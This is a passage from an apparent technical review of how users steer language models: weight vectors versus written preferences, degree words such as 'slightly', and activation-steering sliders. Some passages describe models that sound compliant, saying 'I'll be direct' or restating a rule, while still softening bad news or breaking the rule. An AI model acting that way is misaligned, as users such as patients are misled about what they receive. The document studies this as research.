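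The approach can scale beyond two or three axes. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) reports better results than 15 other methods in tests covering 14 axes and 200 weightings. However, the method starts from a separately aligned model for each axis, so those models must be trained first.

### New combinations of known values

A user can request a new combination of qualities by raising several weights at once. The policy may still drop one of those qualities, because a weighted sum lets a high score on one axis make up for a low score on another. With ten axes weighted 0.1 each, an answer that scores 0.9 on nine axes and 0 on the tenth totals 0.81 and beats an answer that scores 0.8 on all ten. If the tenth axis is honesty about bad news, a patient reading the answer may never notice that the bad news was left out or softened.

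The axes can also interfere with each other inside the model, so pushing it towards one value often moves it along others that the user left at zero. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* measures these overlaps and corrects for them. It proves that, for any weight vector, the correction cancels movement only on the values with zero weight and keeps the requested emphasis on the rest. The proof concerns movement along the model's internal directions, and the effect on the text was harder to detect. For mixed vectors, the paper's overall measure is the difference between two win rates, both near chance.

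Written preferences can include conditions and exceptions that a weighted sum cannot, but models tend to miss some items in a long list. If a model follows each instruction 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will follow every instruction in a list of three 86% of the time, in a list of ten 60%, and in a list of twenty 36%. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) found that, across the models it tested, the share of answers that satisfied every instruction fell as the list grew, while the share of individual instructions followed fell less. The patient's request is short by comparison, with three requirements.

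*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier test of 20 models on lists of 10 to 500 rules, each requiring the model to include a given keyword. The strongest models' performance held steady up to a certain number of rules and then declined sharply. Including a keyword is much easier than being plain and blunt at once, so with real preferences the decline probably starts at fewer rules.

Some of this loss is easy to reverse. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating the instructions at the end of the prompt often brings joint compliance back to 90–100%, so the model could follow the rules but failed to apply them when they appeared only earlier in the prompt. Conflicts between a rule and the task are more serious. In one case from the same paper, a formatting requirement cut a model's accuracy on school maths problems from 93% to 27%.

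A combination can also mix different kinds of preference. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gave reward models user profiles that combined values, such as religious or secular views, with styles, such as warm or terse. When the profile did not specify which mattered more, the reward model in effect set the weights. Regardless of size, the models tended to favour the response that matched the user's style over the one that matched the user's values. A user who cares more about values would have to say so in the profile.

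### New axes and their cost

A fixed weight vector has no entry for a new axis, and the formula for the target policy shows why reweighting the old axes can't always make up for this. Take two answers, A and B, with identical scores on every existing axis. For any weight vector w, w·r(A) equals w·r(B), so

π_w(A) / π_w(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B).

If two answers are equally detailed, plain and warm, but one softens the result only because the patient's daughter is present and the other softens it regardless, the patient can't use the sliders to favor either one. Every weighting leaves the odds between the two answers the same as in the original model. The sliders can help with a new quality like this only if it happens to correlate with one they already control.

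To add the axis properly, a developer needs examples of it, a way to score it and more training. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) shows a way to do this with relatively little work. The developers started with vectors for helpfulness and safety, then added psychological support and honesty about the limits of the model's knowledge. Each new axis needed its own dataset and newly trained preference models, and the developers merged the results into a single model. All four qualities improved, with a slight tradeoff that the paper calls an alignment tax. The developers didn't have to retrain the whole system, but a patient still couldn't add an axis this way during a conversation.

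Steering vectors make it even easier to add a new preference, since a developer can extract one from contrasting examples without training the policy. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for a range of writing preferences and used them for summaries and emails. But some traits responded much better than others, and a vector could become less effective when they moved it from the style examples to the actual writing task.

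MAESTRO can be applied to a new axis with less work because its prompt contains both the weights and a description of each axis. Lee and colleagues took a policy trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, changed only the prefix, and tested it on trade-offs between humour and helpfulness. They also ran the reverse test. The policy covered most of the range of trade-offs, four to five times the range the starting model covered with the same prompts. They conclude that it had learned to follow a stated preference, even on axes outside its training.

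That conclusion may be too strong. Both pairs include helpfulness, so only one axis was new. The description of humour begins "keep it brief and casual", while the description of helpfulness specifies thorough, detailed answers, and the humour scorer gives higher scores to short replies. The policy had already learned to switch between long, helpful answers and refusals as short as a single sentence, so some of the transfer could come from control over length. An axis unrelated to length would have been a stricter test.

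### MetaAligner: naming the axis in words

*MetaAligner* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea. The system, which is unrelated to Xu and colleagues' Meta-Aligner, leaves the policy unchanged and adds a second model that edits the policy's answers. The editor receives the question, the answer and a list of objectives described in text, with an instruction to improve the answer on those objectives.

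Yang and colleagues built their training data from pairs of answers that people or models had already compared on several axes. For each pair, an algorithm sorts the axes by whether the first answer wins, the second wins or they tie. If the first answer is more honest and the second more helpful, the pair produces two training examples. One asks the editor to turn the second answer into the first to improve honesty, and the other asks for the reverse to improve helpfulness. The algorithm also shuffles the order in which the objectives are listed. The editor is therefore trained on many combinations of objectives and has to use the list to determine which way to edit.

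To test new axes, Yang and colleagues trained editors on four objectives (instruction following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness). They then added six new ones to the list, one at a time and without retraining: specific, factual, readable, fair, repeat and length. The editors revised Llama 2 70B's answers to 2,700 questions, and GPT-4 compared the revisions with reference answers.

Naming the new objective raised the 7-billion-parameter editor's win rate by 25.17 percentage points for "specific", 14.5 for "factual" and 17.5 for "readable". With all ten objectives in the list, the six new ones gained an average of 14.25 points over the unedited answers. The trained objectives generally had higher win rates. New objectives could interfere with one another. Adding "fair" improved fairness but lowered the scores for readability and factual accuracy.

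Several of these objectives are close to the training ones. "Factual" is nearly synonymous with "truthful", and a more specific answer is often more helpful. Yang and colleagues also found that editing for instruction following alone improved the other three trained objectives, so general quality probably accounts for part of the gains. It can't easily account for all of them, because adding a new objective's description to the list sharply raised that objective's win rate. "Length", the least similar objective, is a better test, and only the 13-billion-parameter editor handled it well.

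MetaAligner combines features of both interfaces. Its axes are sentences, so a user can add one without retraining, but the list has no weights. A user can ask for both honesty and humour, but not for an 80/20 split between them. The editor also has to process every answer, so each response takes more time and compute.

### How new the unseen preferences were

Other tests of written preferences also kept the new items close to the training items. Janus's test messages fell under the same four dimensions as its training messages, and RewardAnything's held-out principles came from the same writers and the same five categories as its training principles. Zhang and colleagues held out whole categories when testing safety rules, and their trained Llama model scored lower on rules that involved those categories. But the held-out categories still called for the same kind of decision as the rest,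 which was whether to allow some risky content.

Format rules allow a cleaner test because a program can check them. IFEval, a widely used benchmark, has only 25 types of checkable constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) argues that, because models have overfitted to other small benchmarks, researchers need unseen constraints to tell whether a model has learned to follow instructions in general or only the ones it practised.

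Training can carry over to such constraints. *Beyond the Trade-off* (2025) trained reasoning models using reinforcement learning without outside labels, then tested them on benchmarks whose constraints were entirely different from those in training. The models followed these constraints better after training, and their general abilities held up. This is probably better evidence of reach than success on a new wording of a familiar style, though most constraints of this kind are easier to specify than "do not soften bad news".

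### Rare preferences and preferences against the model's habits

The tests so far mostly ask for qualities that most people would like. *Inverse IFEval* (2025) instead lists the habits that fine-tuning usually instils and tests models on instructions that break them, such as giving advice from several angles without bullet points, lists or paragraph breaks. The benchmark has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. LLM judges, which reached 98% accuracy against human experts, score the answers. The table shows English results for some of the models.

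| Model | Overall | Code without comments | Unconventional formatting | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 75.7 | 82.9 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 73.7 | 83.7 | 72.7 | 75.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6 | 75.6 | 56.6 | 86.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 67.2 | 80.1 | 47.5 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 54.2 | 79.7 | 57.9 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 40.3 | 85.4 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
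| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.4 | 72.0 | 30.3 | 0.0 |

Even the best model failed about a quarter of the time on short, explicit instructions. Reasoning before answering helped Qwen3 overall, but not when the request was to leave comments out of code. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The researchers don't claim that the instructions are useful in themselves, and compare them to IQ test questions, which measure an ability that people use elsewhere.

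Earlier models had this problem too. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports tests of ChatGPT on counterintuitive rules, such as a negation with its meaning flipped. On a strict measure, its accuracy fell to 10–20% in most settings, compared with more than 20%, and often more than 30%, under normal instructions. Replacing ordinary words with invented ones helped more often than it hurt, perhaps because the new words had no associations from pretraining.

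Reward models that read text can also respond only weakly to a written description. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) placed a description of a person or group before survey questions and found that the opinions reward models favoured shifted little, with effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15. A policy trained with such a reward model would probably learn the reward model's default opinions, whatever the description.

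How rarely a model shows a behaviour doesn't alone determine whether steering can reach it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tested behaviours that a model almost never shows by chance, some as rarely as one answer in 100,000. A steering method always produced Chinese characters and profanity often enough, and always failed on mentions of goblins and on contrastive phrasing, though both groups included equally rare behaviours. For Chinese characters, steering also kept answers closer to what the model would naturally write with that behaviour than a written instruction did (a divergence of 11.9 against 23.9 on the smallest model). For contrastive phrasing, the written instruction did better. However, *Steering Code LLMs with Activation Directions for Language and Library Control* (2026) found that common targets, such as Python and NumPy, were generally easier to induce than less common ones, such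 as Boost and CuPy. How easy a preference is to reach probably depends on how the model represents it, which a user cannot see.

### What written preferences inherit from pretraining

A written description of a new preference can draw on what the model learned in pretraining from texts such as medical leaflets, condolence letters and legal opinions, while a new entry in a weight vector means nothing until someone trains the model to use it. MetaAligner's results support this. Among editors trained on the same data for the same four objectives, the 1.1-billion-parameter one improved little on most new objectives, while the 7-billion and 13-billion ones reached average win rates of 48.5% and 61.25% on them. The larger models presumably did better because of what they had learned in pretraining.

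The objection is that a model can sound compliant without changing what it does. *Absurd World* (2026) cites benchmarks in which models described a rule correctly and then broke it, especially where the rule conflicted with what they had learned. Similarly, in Dierking and colleagues' one-sided training, some models stopped choosing the option that expressed the opposing value but could still write in favour of that value. A reader who saw only their essays would conclude that the models had adopted the requested view.

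The two positions are compatible if "following a written preference" covers two different abilities. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) distinguishes between using context to bring out knowledge the model already has and using it to override the model's tendencies. Across three model families, current post-training improved the first ability and damaged the second. The paper's training method often repaired some of the damage, so the limit depends at least partly on how the model is trained.

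The patient's request for "plain words" is therefore easy to follow, because the training data contains many plain explanations and preference training rewards them. "Do not soften bad news" may be harder, since preference training probably favours a reassuring tone. The model might open with "I'll be direct with you" but still describe the kidneys as "a little slow". No study described here tests this case, but the pattern of failures suggests that users should be most careful when they ask for something a model normally avoids.

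### A fair head-to-head test

None of these studies compares a weight vector with a written preference on the same held-out axis. Yang and colleagues compared MetaAligner with numeric methods, but only on trained objectives, because the numeric methods could not accept the six new ones. *PosteriorBench* compares steering with written instructions on the same behaviours, but neither method uses reward axes.

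A fair test would train two copies of one model with the same prompts, known axes and amount of compute. One copy would receive preferences as weights, and the other as sentences describing the same trade-offs. To handle a new axis, the weight-based copy needs labelled comparisons and a reward model, while the text-based copy needs only a description. Researchers should therefore train both copies on the new comparisons and report results after 0, 100 and 1,000 of them. With no comparisons, the weight-based copy can only reweight its old axes, so its score would show how much of the new axis they already cover.

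The test axes would have to differ in meaning from the training axes. If "truthful" is in the training set, "factual" shouldn't be in the test set. Researchers can't remove a quality from pretraining, so some of the test axes should be arbitrary rules invented for the experiment, such as putting the date of the next appointment before any bad result. Others should go against the model's habits.

Human raters who don't know which copy wrote each answer should do the scoring, since an LLM judge may share the habits of the model that generated the training data. The raters should also score some answers against a preference nobody requested, because a gain that also appears there reflects only a general improvement in quality. A single written preference and a single weight rarely correspond to the same amount of a quality, so the researchers should compare ranges of settings, with answer length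 held equal.

The number of axes matters more than the number of prompts. If a method succeeded on all six randomly chosen new axes, its true failure rate could still be as high as 39% at the 95% confidence level, because 0.61^6 is about 0.05. With 60 axes and no failures, the upper limit would fall to about 5%.

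## Whether "slightly" and "much more" produce graded changes

A model can follow a preference and still get the amount wrong. The patient with the hospital letter asked for an answer "slightly shorter than usual", which probably didn't mean half the usual length. A weight vector expresses amounts as numbers, while a written preference uses degree words such as "slightly", "rather" and "much more". If a model treats these words as interchangeable, the user loses most of the control that a number would give.

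### Order, calibration and stability

Suppose the patient asks for slightly shorter, shorter and much shorter answers, and a developer counts the words in each reply. The invented figures below show how an ideal model would respond.

| Instruction | Kidney letter, usually 200 words | Discharge summary, usually 600 words |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly shorter | 180 | 540 |
| Shorter | 140 | 420 |
| Much shorter | 100 | 300 |

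The function g(w, s) gives the change that degree word w produces in situation s. The first requirement is order, which means that g should grow as the words get stronger. The cuts for the kidney letter are 20, 60 and 100 words. The second requirement, calibration, is stricter because g should grow by equal amounts from one word to the next. Each step in the table removes another 20% of the usual length. The third requirement is stability, which means that g should stay the same when s changes. "Slightly" removes a tenth of the words from both documents.

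Calibration and stability both depend on choices that the wording leaves open. "Slightly" removes 20 words from one document and 60 from the other, so its effect is stable as a percentage but not as a word count. The steps between the three phrases can be equal only if someone first assigns the phrases to settings 1, 2 and 3, whereas a slider shows its numbers to the user.

A model can also order its changes correctly but space them too unevenly to be useful. For example, it might cut 5, 6 and 150 words when asked for progressively larger cuts.

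### How people interpret degree words

People do not fully meet these demands either, so a human baseline is needed before judging models. The psychologist Norman Cliff (1955), in *The Relation of Adverb-Adjective Word Combinations to Their Components*, proposed that some words multiply the psychological value of others. He developed the idea in *Adverbs as Multipliers* (1959), where people rated phrases such as "extremely lovable" on a scale from unfavourable to favourable. Hersh and Caramazza (1976), in *A Fuzzy Set Approach to Modifiers and Vagueness in Natural Language*, give his model as

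x_ij = c_i · s_j + K

Here x_ij is the rating of adverb i combined with adjective j, c_i is the adverb's multiplier and s_j is the adjective's own value, which can be positive or negative. K corrects for the rating scale's arbitrary zero point.

In an invented example of the formula, the scale runs from 0 to 10 with neutral at 5, so K = 5. "Polite" has a value of 2 and "rude" a value of −3, and the multipliers are 0.5 for "slightly", 1.25 for "very" and 1.5 for "extremely". "Slightly polite" then gets 6, "polite" 7, "very polite" 7.5 and "extremely polite" 8. For "rude", the same adverbs give 3.5, 2, 1.25 and 0.5. Moving from "slightly" to "extremely" shifts the rating by 2 points for "polite" and 3 for "rude", although the multipliers are the same for both.

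Cliff tested 10 adverbs with 15 adjectives, and Hersh and Caramazza call the model's predictions extremely accurate. The only deviation was that K varied slightly from one adjective to another. The model also explains why "unusually average" sounds odd, since "average" has a value near zero and multiplying it barely changes it. Of the three demands, Cliff's results support order and one kind of stability, in which each adverb keeps its multiplier across adjectives. The formula doesn't require the multipliers to be evenly spaced.

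Hersh and Caramazza object that the model treats a phrase's meaning as a point on a scale and any spread as noise. They asked people which squares in a set of different sizes fit phrases such as "very small" and "sort of large". Each phrase seemed to cover a range with gradual edges, and they regard this spread as part of the meaning. If they are right, "slightly shorter" has no single correct word count. A tester can fairly call a 60% cut wrong, but has little basis for preferring 8% to 12%.

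Some sets of words are close to evenly spaced. Mutebi, Slack and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretation of verbal descriptors for response options*, asked people to place the answer options of health questionnaires on a scale from 0 to 10. One set was "not at all", "a little bit", "somewhat", "quite a bit" and "very much". On average, people placed the second and fourth options at 2.35 and 7.65, close to the 2.5 and 7.5 that even spacing would give. Only two of the five sets came this close, and people's reading of "somewhat" varied with their age and education. People typing requests to a chatbot use whichever word comes to mind instead of choosing an evenly spaced set, as a questionnaire writer can.

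Bennett and Goodman (2015), in *Extremely costly intensifiers are stronger than quite costly ones*, asked 29 people to guess the price of a laptop, a watch and a coffee maker, each described as expensive with one of 40 intensifiers, such as "quite", "very" or "phenomenally". Longer and rarer intensifiers led to higher guesses. For a word of average rarity, each extra syllable raised the guess by about 9%. But length and rarity together accounted for only 1.5% of the variation in the guesses. Adding differences between people and between objects raised the figure to 72%.

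Bennett and Goodman explain the pattern by hypothesizing that "very expensive" and "phenomenally expensive" have the same literal meaning, a price above some threshold. The listener assumes that a speaker would use a long, rare word only for a reason, and so infers a higher threshold. The linguist Nouwen contrasts this view with what he calls Cliff's law, in which the adverb's meaning can be the multiplier itself.

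A 1993 survey result that Nouwen cites supports the first view. People who answered two versions of a question said they were satisfied with life on 3.92 days a week and very satisfied on 2.17. Another group, asked only how often they were very satisfied, said 3.68 days. "Very" had a large effect on people who could compare the two wordings and almost none on people who couldn't. The pattern was the same for "dissatisfied", with figures of 1.51 and 0.76 for the first group and 1.48 for the second. A fair comparison between people and a model should therefore give both the same chance to see the alternatives.

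### Ten degree words in a resource-allocation task

Tabach (May 2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, measured how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from October 2025, responds to degree words by making it choose a number. The model could change how a group of architects divided their time among three tasks, with shares that had to total 100%. A fixed program then calculated the effect of the new division, so all the variation came from the model.

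The ten words ranged from "slightly" to "drastically", in six tiers of strength. Tabach chose the order himself, guided by a standard grammar of English, and has not yet checked it with human raters. Half of the runs used a temperature of 0, where the model nearly always picks the most probable next token, and half used 0.7, which allows more variation. Each prompt ran 30 times at each temperature, always in a fresh session, for 6,620 runs in total.

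In the first condition, the model received only the sentence "Architects should spend [word] more time on innovation", with no mention of how much time they already spent on it. The table shows the median share of time the model chose at temperature 0.

| Words | Median share for innovation |
|---|---|
| slightly, marginally, somewhat, mildly | 50% |
| moderately | 45% |
| considerably, substantially, significantly | 60% to 70%, with "considerably" above "substantially" |
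| drastically, dramatically | 70% |

The ten words produced only five different medians. The four weakest gave 50% in all 120 of their runs, so choosing between "slightly" and "somewhat" made no difference. "Moderately" produced less than "slightly". Tabach suggests that the model may have read it as a call for restraint, as in "keep things moderate".

He also suggests that 50% is a hedge, the least committal number for a model unsure how much change the user wants. That may be right, but the experiment did not include a prompt asking for more time on innovation without a degree word. If such a prompt also produced 50%, the four weak words would have had no effect.

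The rank correlation between a word's tier and the chosen share was 0.845, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in order. Because rank correlation penalizes ties only lightly, a model that sorted the ten words into just two groups, the five weakest and the five strongest, and gave every word in a group the same number would score 0.88. Haiku's score is therefore good evidence that it separates weak words from strong ones, but almost no evidence that it makes finer distinctions.

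Tabach also asked for exact shares in 20 control runs, and the model reproduced every number. When a prompt specifies 40%, the model only has to copy the figure into the right field of the tool. These runs checked that the experimental software passed numbers on correctly, and they are weak evidence about other tasks. To make an answer "40% shorter", for example, the model has to estimate the usual length, plan a shorter text and stop in the right place.

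### When the model knows the starting point

The second condition gave the model the current share, as in "The current innovation allocation is 25%. I would like to slightly increase innovation." Tabach used ten starting points from 0% to 89%. He then measured how much of the variation in the ranking of the model's choices each factor could account for when considered alone. The starting point accounted for 0.782 of it and the word for 0.079. (The figures come from separate tests, so they are not shares of one total.)

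The word mattered more than the starting point at low starts and less at high ones, but averaging over all starts hides this. For starts of 25% or below, the word accounted for 65.3% of the variation and the starting point for 12.5%. For starts from 32% to 75%, the word accounted for 6.5% and the starting point for 88.0%. Tabach chose where to divide the range after seeing the results, so the exact figures should be read with some caution, but the change is large. For starts of 0% to 10%, the rank correlation between words and choices was above 0.91, higher than with no stated start. At 75%, it was about zero because all ten words led to the same median of 80%.

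Some of this is sensible, because an architect who already spends 75% of the week on innovation cannot add another 40 points, so the absolute changes have to shrink. To allow for that, one can check whether the changes stayed the same proportion of the remaining room. The last column below is extrapolated from the gap at a start of 0%.

| Starting share | Room left | Observed gap between weaker and stronger words | Gap if the words had kept their share of the room |
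|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 points | about 40 points | 40 points |
| 50% | 50 points | 5 points | 20 points |
| 75% | 25 points | 0 points | 10 points |

The gap shrank much faster than the remaining room, so "significantly" did not correspond to a fixed number of points or a fixed fraction of that room.

The model seems to have been following a different rule, raising the share by one fifth of the points remaining to 100%. Tabach notes that when the starting share was not a round number, such as 18%, 32% or 53%, the increases were not round either (16.4, 13.6 and 9.4 points), and he wonders whether the model was imitating the format of the input. But these increases are exactly one fifth of the remaining 82, 68 and 47 points. The moves from 50% to 60% and from 75% to 80% fit the same rule. Cutting each of the other two tasks by 20% would produce these results. Other results don't fit, such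 as increases from 10% to 15% and from 25% to 30%. Still, a default of one fifth that overrides the degree word would explain why the word stopped mattering at higher starting shares.

When the share started at 89%, the model sometimes left it unchanged. The five weakest words always led to a small increase. "Considerably", "substantially" and "significantly" never led to any change, and "dramatically" did so in only 1 run out of 30. When the model made no change, it replied in text, usually pointing out that the shares must add up to 100%. "Drastically" led to a change in 28 runs, with a median new share of 91.2%, which is again an increase of one fifth of the remaining distance to 100%. Replacing "drastically" with "dramatically", which Tabach put in the same tier, would thus usually have turned a small increase into no change.

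Raising the temperature to 0.7 spread out the model's choices but did not restore the distinctions between the words. Without a stated starting point, the ten words still had only six different medians, and the rank correlation was 0.834.

The study tested one small model on one invented task, with requests for increases only. Tabach plans to test the same words on human participants and other models. Until then, his results can't show that Haiku interprets degree words worse than people do. Each session contained only one degree word, and in the 1993 survey "very" made almost no difference to people in that situation. Haiku might have produced a finer scale if the prompt had listed all ten words or if the user had already tried a weaker one. The task also required a number, and a model that gives the same number for "slightly" and "somewhat" might still write different prose for them.

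### Degree words in writing

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues prompted models with characters described by trait adjectives and qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely", then had the models fill in a standard personality questionnaire as those characters. Each trait had nine levels, from "extremely" in one direction, through neutral, to "extremely" in the other. In the larger instruction-trained models, the questionnaire scores followed the requested levels closely. The researchers also had a model write social media posts under such prompts. A separate program estimated personality from the posts, and its scores tended to agree with the questionnaire scores.

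This extends the evidence for order to written text, but the effect of the qualifiers is hard to isolate because levels 1 to 4 use one set of adjectives and levels 6 to 9 use their opposites. A model that responded only to whether the character was shy, neutral or outgoing would still reach a rank correlation of 0.91 with the nine levels. Testing whether "very" differs from "extremely" would require looking at the four levels on one side alone.

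Gallego's experiment with rubric-based prompts, described earlier, partly tests how well models match degrees described in words. Before training, two of his models already kept low, moderate and extremely high targets in the right order, but their answers often fell outside the requested band. Training corrected much of this, so a developer can teach a model what a few named levels mean, at least on the rubrics used in training.

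Degree words can also have inconsistent effects on a model's internal state. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (August 2026) asked 25 open models to copy a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as bread. They measured how strongly the concept appeared in the models' activations. Some prompts asked the model to think about bread "intensely", and others "at intensity 3 out of 4". In most models, the four numeric levels produced activations in the right order. The word "intensely" worked very well in some models, but its effect was less consistent across models. The researchers suggest that each model may represent such adverbs in its own way.

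Another possible reason is that "3 out of 4" specifies where the scale ends, while "intensely" doesn't. Prompts with "formality 2/7" share this advantage. But Kowalski and colleagues measured activations while the visible text stayed the same, so their result may not carry over to the tone of a letter. They also scored only the order of the four levels, so it's unclear whether the steps were even.

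### Which demands current models meet

Current models probably produce changes in the right order when the degree words are far apart. Haiku separated "slightly" from "drastically", Gallego's models separated "low" from "extremely high", and the personality scores moved in the requested direction. But Haiku did not distinguish between four neighbouring words, and it reversed the order of others. Larger models may well do better. Tabach's test would be easy to repeat on them, and it would be more informative if it included a prompt with no degree word and presented the words together as well as separately.

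None of these studies shows a model that meets the demand for calibration. Haiku did not, because "slightly" and "somewhat" had the same effect while stronger words produced jumps of 5 or 10 points. A developer could work around this as questionnaire designers do, by measuring the effects of many words and offering users only those whose effects are evenly spaced. For answer length, the developer might test 20 phrases on a few hundred prompts, count the words in the replies and keep the five phrases with the most even spacing.

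That workaround depends on stable effects, and stability was where Haiku did worst. A table of effects measured at starting shares of 10% would have been useless at 75%. Similarly, if a developer measures "slightly shorter" on 600-word answers, the result may not hold when the usual answer is 60 words and there is little left to cut. Human speakers also adjust degree words to the situation, and users would be annoyed by a model that didn't. But Haiku's adjustment didn't preserve the differences between the words, and a user couldn't have told this from its reply.

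The patient can avoid part of the problem by naming an amount. "About 150 words" does not depend on how the model interprets "slightly", although the model still has to produce that length. The patient has no unit for bluntness, so the effect of "slightly less gentle" depends on the model's interpretation, and the patient can check the result only by reading the answer and asking again.

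## Sliders that change the model's computation while it writes

A slider could give the patient the missing unit for bluntness if moving it changes something inside the model in proportion. Models can be trained to respond this way to weights on reward axes, but developers can also alter a model's calculations as it writes each token, without changing its parameters. One way is to add a vector to the model's activations. Another is to run the model with and without a phrase such as "be blunt" and magnify or shrink the difference the phrase makes.

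### Finding a direction from contrasting examples

A language model processes each token in a stack of layers, and the state that passes from one layer to the next is a long list of numbers, written h. Activation steering relies on the finding that some qualities of a text correspond roughly to directions in the space of these states. To find a direction for bluntness, a developer could collect fifty blunt and fifty gentle explanations of hospital letters, run the model on them and record h each time. The simplest steering vector, v, is the average state for the blunt texts minus the average for the gentle ones. While the model writes an answer, the system replaces h with

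h′ = h + αv

and the slider sets α.

Suppose a state had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 2) for blunt texts and (1, 3) for gentle ones. Then v is (2, −1). At α = 0.5, the state (1.5, 2.5) becomes (2.5, 2), and at α = −0.5 it becomes (0.5, 3). The remaining layers continue from the altered state.

Bo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, tried three ways of computing v and settled on a linear probe, a small classifier that separates the two sets of texts by their states. The probe computes v·h + b, where b is a constant, and a larger result means a higher probability that the text belongs to the first set. After steering, the result is

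v·(h + αv) + b = v·h + b + α‖v‖²

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. Equal steps in α therefore raise the probe's result by equal amounts. The text may still change unevenly, because the later layers transform the altered state in nonlinear ways.

A vector also captures every difference between the two sets of examples. For everyday planning tasks such as choosing restaurants and gifts, Bo and colleagues had GPT-4o write 50 to 80 sample answers for each end of five dimensions: cost (budget or luxury), ambiance (touristy or hipster), age (kids or adults), time (evening or morning) and cuisine (Asian or American). Five of the eight sample answers they print for adults mention drinks such as cocktails, wine or beer, so moving the slider towards "adults" may bring up a lot of bars, even for an adult who doesn't drink.

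### The working range of a steering vector

Bo and colleagues tested these vectors on five open models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters. They put 30 real user questions to each model, such as a request for the best restaurants in San Francisco, and varied the strength from −30 to 30. To measure how far an answer leaned towards one end of a dimension, they compared it with Yelp reviews. For cost, the reference texts were several hundred positive reviews of places in the cheapest price band and several hundred in the most expensive. The measure is

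Effect = cos(e, ē₊) − cos(e, ē₋)

Here e is the answer's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and ē₊ and ē₋ are the average embeddings of the two sets of reviews. The cosine of two embeddings, cos, is larger when their directions are closer.

Strong steering can also turn the text into nonsense, so the researchers divided the gain in effect by the factor by which perplexity increased. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is according to a language model. In an invented example, a moderate setting that adds 0.06 to the effect and multiplies perplexity by 1.2 scores 0.05, while a stronger setting that adds 0.09 but triples perplexity scores 0.03.

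On this corrected measure, the effect grew almost linearly with steering strength within a working range and weakened outside it. The range was about −10 to 10 for StableLM 2 1.6B and Qwen2.5 7B, and about −30 to 30 for Mistral 7B and the two Gemma 2 models. The interface hides this difference by showing every user a scale from −100 to 100 and converting it to the model's own range.

This is better evidence of calibrated control than any described so far for degree words, but it concerns averages over 30 questions. Single answers could still jump from one style to another, as they did in the worked example with a small β. The scores also measure similarity to reviews, mostly of restaurants, so an answer can score higher by using the vocabulary of expensive places. Zero on the slider is the model's default, which wasn't always neutral. Without steering, the models' answers already leaned towards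 touristy places and towards adults.

Users will also type preferences while a slider is set. Bo and colleagues repeated the test with sentences such as "I am an early riser" added to the questions, which mostly shifted the steered result up or down. The shift was large for time, but for cost only Gemma 2 9B changed by a statistically significant amount. In one example, the slider is set to budget, and a user asks what to pack for a family camping trip and adds a preference for luxury. The model lists simple pop-up tents and backpacking tents.

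The researchers consider this useful because the slider sets the user's lasting preference and the prompt adjusts the answer within that preference. Someone on a low income who wants a treat would get the better end of what they can afford. But someone who wants to splurge once would have to notice the slider and move it. By contrast, a written instruction overrides GPT-5's verbosity setting.

### Directions found in the model's own drafts

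Someone has to choose the dimensions before collecting contrasting examples. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) removed this step with a writing tool that looks for dimensions separately for each prompt.

A 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, writes 30 drafts in answer to the prompt, with enough randomness that they differ. The system records the model's state at layer 21 and averages it over each draft, giving one vector per draft. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first three directions become candidate sliders.

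These directions have no names, and which end counts as positive is arbitrary. The system therefore shows three drafts from each end to another model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which writes a label of one or two words and picks the end with more of that quality. If necessary, the system flips the direction to make that end positive. The labels were Urgency, Formality and Directness for an urgent message about a production crash, and Vividness, Sensory and Dissonance for a description of a thunderstorm.

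The system also drops a slider if its label shares four consecutive letters with the label of a more prominent one. This removes "Vividness" when "Vivid" is already there, but it would also remove "Informative" if "Formality" were there.

Mallavarapu and Gu had tested the discovery method in an earlier study, in which eight people described 245 sliders they wanted for 20 prompts. About 73% of the discovered directions matched one of these requests. The top two directions covered an average of 44% of the requests, and the researchers estimate that two directions could have covered at most 52%. The same analysis on the drafts' text, without the model's activations, reached only 38% and 21% on these two measures. So the activations seem to contain information about style that is hard to get from the words alone.

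However, the method can only find qualities that vary between the drafts. If all 30 explanations of the kidney letter soften the result, bluntness will not appear among the directions, even though the patient wants to change it.

For such cases, the user can type in a dimension. Llama 3 8B Instruct writes two opposite descriptions of it for the current prompt, Qwen generates text following each one, and the system subtracts one set's average layer-21 state from the other's to get a vector. This took about 19 seconds on average. HyperSteer needs a specially trained network for this step.

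The new vector depends on how well Qwen follows the two descriptions. If Qwen softens the news even when told to be blunt, the two sets of text will barely differ. The system still scales the difference to a standard length, so the slider would move the model a normal distance in a nearly random direction. A typed dimension can therefore fail for the same reason as a written instruction, and users couldn't tell from the slider's label.

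To apply the sliders, DimSteer changes the state at layer 21 for each token as the model writes it:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · (α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …)

Each v has length 1 and each α runs from −1.5 to 1.5. The factor ‖h‖ scales the added vector to the length of the state h, so a slider at α = 1 always adds a vector as long as h. A slider at 1.5 is a large intervention. If v is at right angles to h, it turns the state by 56 degrees and makes it 1.8 times as long.

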